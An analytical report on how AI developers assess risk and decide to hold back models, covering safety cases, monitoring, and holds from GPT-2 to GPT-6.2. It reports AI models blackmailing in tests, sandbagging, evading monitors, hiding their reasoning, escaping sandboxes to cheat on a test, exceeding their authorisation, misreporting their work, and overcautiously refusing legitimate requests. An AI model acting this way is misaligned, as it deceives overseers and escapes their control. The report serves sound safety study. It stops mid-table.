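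Improved test results can be hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers put models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email, under threat of being replaced. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later Claude models never did so in the original test, after Anthropic had changed its training. But Anthropic cautioned that the models might have known about the test. A follow-up study in 2026 avoided that problem by using new scenarios, but it ran each model only 20 times. The researchers warned against using such results to rank models by safety. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of 14% in that scenario.

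Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. This could affect capability tests as well as tests of behaviour, because a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, with or without instructions to do so. More realistic tests should help, but researchers can't be sure how much, since a model that recognises a test does not always show it.

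Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that developers overstate the reliability of their alignment assessments. It considers the tests of whether models can evade oversight particularly weak, because the models probably recognise them and the testers may not have elicited the models' full ability. METR (2026) likewise disagreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mainly about the model's awareness of being tested.

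Researchers can look for further evidence in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model plans something harmful there, a monitor may catch it. But written reasoning is good evidence only while it reflects what drives the model's actions. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed written reasoning to this kind of pressure. As the reasoning becomes harder to read or less faithful, finding no harmful plans in it becomes weaker evidence that the model has none.

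### Safety margins

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by leaving a margin, such as using more steel in a bridge when they aren't sure how strong the steel is. Anthropic's 2023 policy also set a margin, measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold. It wanted tests that would give a warning at no more than one-sixth of the effective compute that a dangerous model would need. If a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute shows no warning sign, the dangerous level should be above 6 units. The next test comes at 4 units. Even if the model passed the warning point just after the previous test, effective compute could still grow by half before reaching the dangerous level, so training could continue while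 testers finished their work.

Setting the warning point requires knowing how capabilities will grow with compute, up to a level that no model has yet reached. Anthropic did not know this, so it later dropped the sixfold figure. The August 2026 Risk Report still lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale. Effective compute also leaves out what a model gains from better tools.

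How long a sixfold buffer lasts also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the buffer lasts about ten months. If AI-assisted research doubles the pace, to an 81-fold increase in a year, the buffer lasts about five months.

The tenfold safety factor for first doses in drug trials also depends on extrapolating from animals to people, which failed in the TGN1412 trial. A rough margin is still better than none, and a company could have kept one while admitting that six was a guess. But a developer that treats such a figure as a measurement may think it has more time than it does.

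### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. It applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 at level 2. The relevant capability threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model was over this threshold. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the technical report Anthropic published with the model, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The model clearly improved the plans, but the trial did not show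 how many participants could have carried one out, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block those related to such weapons. It also made the model's weights harder to steal by limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that held them and requiring a second person to approve certain kinds of access. The company said it would keep studying the model and might relax the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

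In practice this was a readiness criterion, because doubt was enough to trigger the stronger protections. It was also fairly easy to satisfy. Anthropic already had the protections ready, so it could release the model with them and did not have to choose between releasing a possibly dangerous model and cancelling it. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to introduce level 3 at reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of higher levels, and that one company might not be able to achieve some of their protections alone.

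The stronger protections were also imperfect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. Anthropic also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A developer that responds to an unresolved capability by adding safeguards therefore also needs evidence of how well the safeguards work.

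In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show the risk was high, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic helped support a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such long studies end.

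If a trial finds that last year's model helps beginners make dangerous progress, this year's stronger model probably does too, but the new model might provide such help even if the trial finds none. A developer could solve this by delaying the release of its newest model until a trial of that model is finished, but the wait might be longer than the time between models.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its precaution did little to persuade them. Being unable to rule out that a model had reached the threshold was enough for Anthropic's own decision, but it was a weak public argument for requiring others to take similar precautions.

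### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine test results with what researchers know about a model's training, the limits on its access and the chance of detecting misbehavior. Unlike a table of scores, it also shows the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first trial run, in October. They concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of its deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It covers the company's models as of 15 July, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos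 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

The misalignment part of the report considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort across safety research or undermine particular projects. It might leave hidden flaws in code, or corrupt training data, to help future models. It might copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed inside the company. It might interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

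The central argument distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it may have missed. The second kind could be "pervasive" and appear in many situations, or "context-dependent" and appear only in particular ones.

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little harm from it | Would the company stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has seen examples, but they look like excessive eagerness to finish a task (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
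| Unknown and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | It is harder to exclude, but a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model is low. Nobody can test for a route that no one has imagined, so Claim 7 is difficult to support with more than careful thought.

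The most important claim is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and assess them. If it is true, $m$ in the formula above is small, and the absence of alarming findings is good evidence that there is little to find. If it is false, much of the evidence for the other claims also loses its value.

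Claim 3 shows why this matters. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
- The training that produced the current models is somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment.
- The alignment assessment of the current models found none.

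Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of four arguments alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining arguments justifies this added confidence if their errors are independent. In a simplified example where each argument has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a badly misaligned model, all four would be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model can hide from every method, the figure rises to about 11%, and adding more arguments of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

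By the time Anthropic published the argument about deliberately misaligned models, it had become less confident in it after the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models did serious harm without anyone training them to. Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute, which bear on how harmful the known misalignment is.

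Claim 5 makes a stronger argument for harms that Anthropic could reverse. A model inclined to cause such harm would probably try repeatedly, with some attempts occurring where the company monitors. Monitors would probably notice at least one, and staff would then intervene. Repetition makes even mediocre monitoring useful. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being caught, monitors have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts.

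However, they have only a 10% chance of catching a single attempt, and one attempt may be enough if a model copies itself to computers outside the company. The argument also fails if the model makes all its attempts where nobody monitors it. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument about irreversible harms, which relies on preventing a model from escaping or running unseen.

Anthropic lists several of these weaknesses. It says that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The list is helpful, but each of these possibilities, if true, would weaken several claims at once, and readers still have to judge how likely they are.

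### METR's review

Anthropic engaged METR to review this part of the report. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though they were less convinced by Anthropic's argument. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its success at training the models to behave well.

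They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. A finding of low risk from such methods is like a failed test with a large $m$, because the report might have been much the same if the risk had been higher.

The disagreement over why the July models were safe matters for judging their successors. If they were safe because they were well aligned, a more capable model with the same training might be safe too. But if they were safe because they lacked the skill to do great harm, each improvement in capability weakens the case for safety, and Anthropic would need better safeguards or better evidence of alignment before concluding that a successor is safe.

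Monitoring is the natural replacement, but METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the published version, and these led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters most for Claim 5, which depends on monitors noticing at least one attempt.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, whereas METR had extensive further data for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the October review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments. Their verdict is therefore good evidence that the written argument falls short, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's actual practices, which might be better or worse than they appear in the report.

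In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that reviewing such arguments is the best use of outside investigators at this stage. She considers companies' safety claims too vague to confirm or refute, and says it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. She would rather have outsiders investigate specific questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it.

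Anthropic's report supports part of Cotra's complaint, since no observation would clearly refute a claim that harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. But the chain of claims let METR identify where the argument was weak, which would have been harder if Anthropic had only said that the models were safe. Developers could answer much of her objection within a safety case by attaching a measurement to each important claim, such as the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors caught, and publishing the cases the monitors missed.

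## When have developers held models back, and on what grounds?

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly held back five notable models since 2019. The holds can be compared by what triggered them, whether a written rule required them, what would end them, and what happened next.

### GPT-2 and the 2025 open-weight model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable English, but published only a small version. OpenAI worried that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company had no written criterion for such a decision and named no condition for ending the hold. It promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

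OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had studied the risk during the nine-month delay. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version, which was already public. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

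The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, or propagandists may have had little use for a model whose text so often became incoherent. The delayed release can't explain much of it, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, using about $50,000 of computing. If outsiders can rebuild a model that cheaply, withholding it delays access by a few months at most.

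OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. That July, it postponed the release for a second time, days before the planned launch. Silicon UK reported that chief executive Sam Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and was not sure how long they would take. He pointed out that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said he wanted a model the company could be proud of "along every axis", so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

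OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Its researchers had first retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might try to do. Even then, the model did not reach "High", the level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This threshold was therefore something close to a criterion for release, although Altman had not named one when the delay began.

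That result covers only the retraining methods available in mid-2025. OpenAI also offered outsiders $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the models, but the contest started after the release, when OpenAI could no longer withdraw the models if someone found a serious danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not making generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In one test, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of trials, compared with less than 1% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

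People who repair software need the same skill as people who attack it. Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organisations, mostly ones that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. This kind of hold gives other people time to prepare and does not depend on learning more about the model. It is useful only if they patch their systems before Anthropic's competitors catch up.

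Anthropic had earlier held the model back from wide use by its own staff for 24 hours while it reviewed the model's alignment, which it had not done with any previous model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic was concerned that it might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

A day is long enough to notice frequent misbehaviour but too short to rule out rare failures. The system card reports that Anthropic's models had on rare occasions taken clearly forbidden actions, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them. Late in its testing, Anthropic also found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to trust its written reasoning too much.

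No written rule required the restriction. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and automated research. It judged the catastrophic risk from all of them to be low, and thought the risk from new kinds of weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Hacking, the ability that worried the company most, was not among the dangers it assessed under the policy.

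The gap in if-then rules mattered in this case. Anthropic was more careful than its policy required. But a company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model without breaking the same policy, and Anthropic could decide differently next time.

Anthropic set no date or test for releasing Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to use what it learned to design the release and safeguards of later models. In June 2026, about two months after selected partners got access to Mythos Preview, it launched a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

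It is difficult to judge whether two months was enough, because Anthropic had not published a criterion for the step. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* observed that, within two weeks in June, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers to sell shares. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Some customers found them too strict, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September partly because of complaints that they refused legitimate requests. Fable 5 was also subject to a government order, which is a different kind of hold from a company's own decision.

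### The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models broke in to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to write attacks on software. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later found a message board the agents had built for themselves. A source told Axios that the incident changed how AI companies thought about building larger models safely.

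Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

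OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It used the time to better isolate its training systems, extend monitoring and raise its standards for alignment. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger runs for future versions of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The large run it had paused restarted on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

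Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the models had weaker safeguards during capability testing than in public use, which makes isolating the test environment more important.

A second pause followed in late September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition rightly puts the burden of proof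 on resuming training, but it doesn't specify which safeguards are needed or what evidence would justify that confidence.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in, and the hold on it had a separate cause. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) distinguishes concern about the security of OpenAI's training from early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. The two concerns overlapped in August, and OpenAI took many of the same measures in response to both.

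On 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even when only staff use it. OpenAI therefore paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It encrypted copies of the model, restricted its access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read its reasoning and alert people who can stop a task. Staff could use new versions as coding agents only after an alignment test and a period of restricted use.

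OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the hold. In August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and extra testing led it to conclude that the model had. OpenAI ended the hold because it judged that its safeguards were now good enough, and determining what the model could do would not have been enough on its own to allow the release.

OpenAI offered the following results, among others, as grounds for going ahead.

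| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that used tricks to get help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went after forbidden targets in a simulation based on the break-in | 56% | 0% |
| Resisted malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

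In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected something Astra was trying to do, and Astra never tried to get around it. OpenAI also tried to check whether Astra had merely learned the tests, so it took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking system it had not used in training.

The share of hidden instructions resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But an attacker may get many attempts. If each one independently had a 0.21% chance of success, about 330 would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, so the calculation shows only why a share above 99% may still be too low for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

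The table's figure of 56% for the earlier model on the simulation based on the break-in is uncertain, because OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% on what appears to be the same test. The difference hardly affects the comparison with zero, but it is large enough to need an explanation.

More importantly, these results compare Astra with weaker models, while OpenAI's framework sets an absolute standard, that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but its greater skill makes each incident three times as harmful on average, the expected harm is 1.5 times what it was. Nobody has measured these quantities for Astra. Its safeguards may have more than compensated for its skill, but a company cannot establish that from a lower rate of misbehaviour alone.

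OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that one risk had grown with Astra, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers told it to. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage on instruction. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that it could probably evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning.

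The case for releasing Astra anyway was that it evaded monitoring mainly when told to, and was less likely than its predecessor to break rules. OpenAI regarded alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. This argument is reasonable if the evidence of good alignment is independent of the weakness in monitoring. The two may be linked, because a model that recognises a test and controls its reasoning could do well on the alignment tests and also escape the monitors.

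On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in the tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It said readers should weigh the results alongside Astra's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. At the launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by examining the model's internal activity or getting it to write out more of its reasoning. According to Axios, other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI.

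That August, however, Anthropic argued that pausing its own models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities outstripped safety work. Both positions make a pause depend on the quality of safeguards, so the companies disagreed over whether each one's safeguards were good enough at the time.

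### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways:

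- It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and avoiding "laziness", meaning that it gives up when it meets an obstacle. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Reducing laziness could make a model more likely to exceed its authorisation. For example, an agent may be unable to open a file because of a typing error that it should correct or a restriction that it should respect. Training that rewards it for finishing the task may teach it to get past both.

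OpenAI's statement gave no test scores or cut-off, and Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short, how many tests it failed or whether GPT-6 Astra would have met the same bar. The decision seems to have followed an internal standard, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI set that standard before seeing the results. Publishing the scores and the cut-off would probably have given attackers little help, because the tests concerned the model's honesty and restraint rather than ways to misuse it.

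Comparison with the previous model appears to have played a part, since Jain described the results as a decline. Refusing to release a model that is less safe than the last one is a simple way to prevent backsliding, but the rule's strictness depends on how safe the last one was. The same results might have counted as progress if GPT-6 Astra had behaved worse.

OpenAI did not announce a plan to repair the model and release it later, though some reports called the decision a delay. It chose to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. Cancelling probably harmed OpenAI less than it sounds, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and OpenAI could use what it had learned in the next version.

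Scientists who commented the next day welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also doubted that better scores alone would show that OpenAI had solved the problem, because training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault "does not necessarily address the underlying issue". He wanted evidence that the improvement held beyond those tests.

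Suppose an agent often claims to have checked its work when it has not. The developer collects 1,000 examples and trains the agent until the false claims disappear. The agent may have become more honest, or it may have learned not to make that particular claim in that kind of task. Either would produce the same score on the original test. To tell them apart, the developer needs to test the agent on tasks that were not used in training, such as reports on purchases or deleted files. Barez would also investigate the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

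Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding it. The comparison supports the decision, but a carmaker has to meet braking standards that someone else sets and publishes, while OpenAI wrote and applied its own. Baronchelli acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He added that tests of a single agent may not predict how a group will behave, since a tendency to overstep could grow as agents interact.

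Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that slowing down was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable limits. Nobody in the group argued that OpenAI should have released the model.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

On 17 November 2026, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both met the Critical threshold for hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, in an internal test using flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine. In a separate assessment by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious phone app read private data without permission. No model solved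 any of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Before expanding staff use of the model, OpenAI tested its behaviour, improved the isolation of the company's research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them.

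GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol fixed only some of the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. They were better at staying within their authorisation, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception".

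Problems with honest reporting were one of OpenAI's two grounds for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it released GPT-6.2 with a decline in the same area. GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller, and failing to mention an obstacle may be less serious than reporting an action that never happened. OpenAI had also added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that substantially reduced the omissions. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, because the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra are not available.

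The instructions also illustrate Barez's objection. They change how the models behave in one product, but the tendency may remain when another company builds the same models into its own software. OpenAI said it was still investigating the causes, which means it released the models before it could explain the fault.

Resistance to jailbreaks also fell in the first tests. OpenAI made the models refuse more high-risk requests, and accepted that this would hinder some legitimate research. As a result, GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, even though it is better at hacking. OpenAI restricted part of the model's ability instead of holding back the whole model, and this restriction works only as long as users can't get around the refusals.

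The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible but not certain, since a model that recognises more tests could get the same score while behaving either worse or just as well in real use. The scores distinguish these cases less clearly than they did for earlier models, so they are weaker grounds for release than the same scores were in September.

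### Models that stay inside the company

Developers do not intend to release every model they train, and they may use unreleased models internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff still used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent tasks and producing data, and the decision not to release it did not limit what it could do within the company.

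On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the report, which relied on more than two dozen sources. The sources described tests in which the models had been difficult or, at times, impossible to control. Some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors.

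Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that its sources had two main concerns. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, which can teach them to exploit the tests and get past restrictions. The models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, so monitors may not notice when this happens. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to stop training new models, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

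The sources are anonymous, and the published accounts do not give enough detail about the models or tests to judge how serious the failures were. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the main claims agree with what OpenAI had already published about weaker monitoring of Astra, and with METR's doubts in October about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The report is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are.

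An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Neither company said what result would make it hold a model back.

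Anthropic's point about internal models is right, and the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example. A company that fears what a model might do on its own has to limit internal deployment too, especially because fewer outsiders can notice misbehaviour there.

Business Today describes a compromise in which companies would offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. People can also benefit from a model without having access to it. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a Claude model that the public cannot use, and a computer can check such a proof without anyone having to trust the model. A large program or a medical recommendation from a model that might mislead its users is much harder to check than a proof.

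### Rules and judgement

| Model | What triggered the hold | Did a published rule require it? | Stated condition for release | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fear of mass-produced fake text | No | None | Full release after nine months |
| Open-weight model (2025) | Unfinished safety tests | OpenAI cited none when it announced the delay | More tests and a review, with no pass mark | Release within a month |
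| Claude Mythos Preview | Demonstrated hacking ability | No | None for this model | A successor reached the public two months later |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Release after 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse honesty and restraint | OpenAI cited an unpublished bar | None, as OpenAI cancelled it | A successor reached the public after 50 days |

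Only the hold on GPT-6 Astra clearly followed a published rule. OpenAI had named the dangerous capability years before any model approached it, so outsiders could see why the company acted and what it had to do next. When to end the hold was still a matter of judgement, because the rule included no standard for how good the safeguards had to be.

The other holds depended on judgement from the start, and two of them dealt with dangers that the published rules did not handle well. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its policy had no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework focuses on severe harm from particular capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on everyday honesty and restraint. If the companies had held models back only when their published rules required it, they might have released both. These cases do not show that rules should replace judgement.

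A better arrangement would let developers stop at their discretion but have them write down more about the conditions for restarting. Drug trials work similarly. A monitoring committee can recommend stopping for a reason nobody foresaw, but a sponsor must meet a threshold set beforehand to claim a benefit. OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for an unexpected fault. It could then have published the score for honest reporting that a successor would need before it tested GPT-6.2.

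Ignorance directly caused some of these holds, but not all. OpenAI did not know how people would misuse GPT-2, how dangerous its open-weight model could become after retraining, or, in early August, whether Astra had reached the Critical level. More study could help answer each of those questions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of abilities it had already seen, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results. Testing the same model for longer would not have removed either reason. The developers needed better safeguards, better-prepared defenders or a different model.

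These five cases are also a biased sample of developers' decisions, because each became known only when a company chose to announce it or a journalist found out. If a developer quietly drops a model after a bad test, or releases one despite an objection from its own staff, there may be no public record. The cases can show what grounds companies have been willing to give for holding a model back, but not how often companies had such grounds and released the model anyway.

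## What power do governments have to delay or stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the five holds described above voluntarily. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a hold by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models it had released three days earlier. The department relied on export law because no US law written for AI gave it that power. The European Union has such a law, but the European Commission has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

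The table covers the main instruments in the EU and the United States. All are in force except New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What the developer must show | Who can order a halt | Is unknown capability enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
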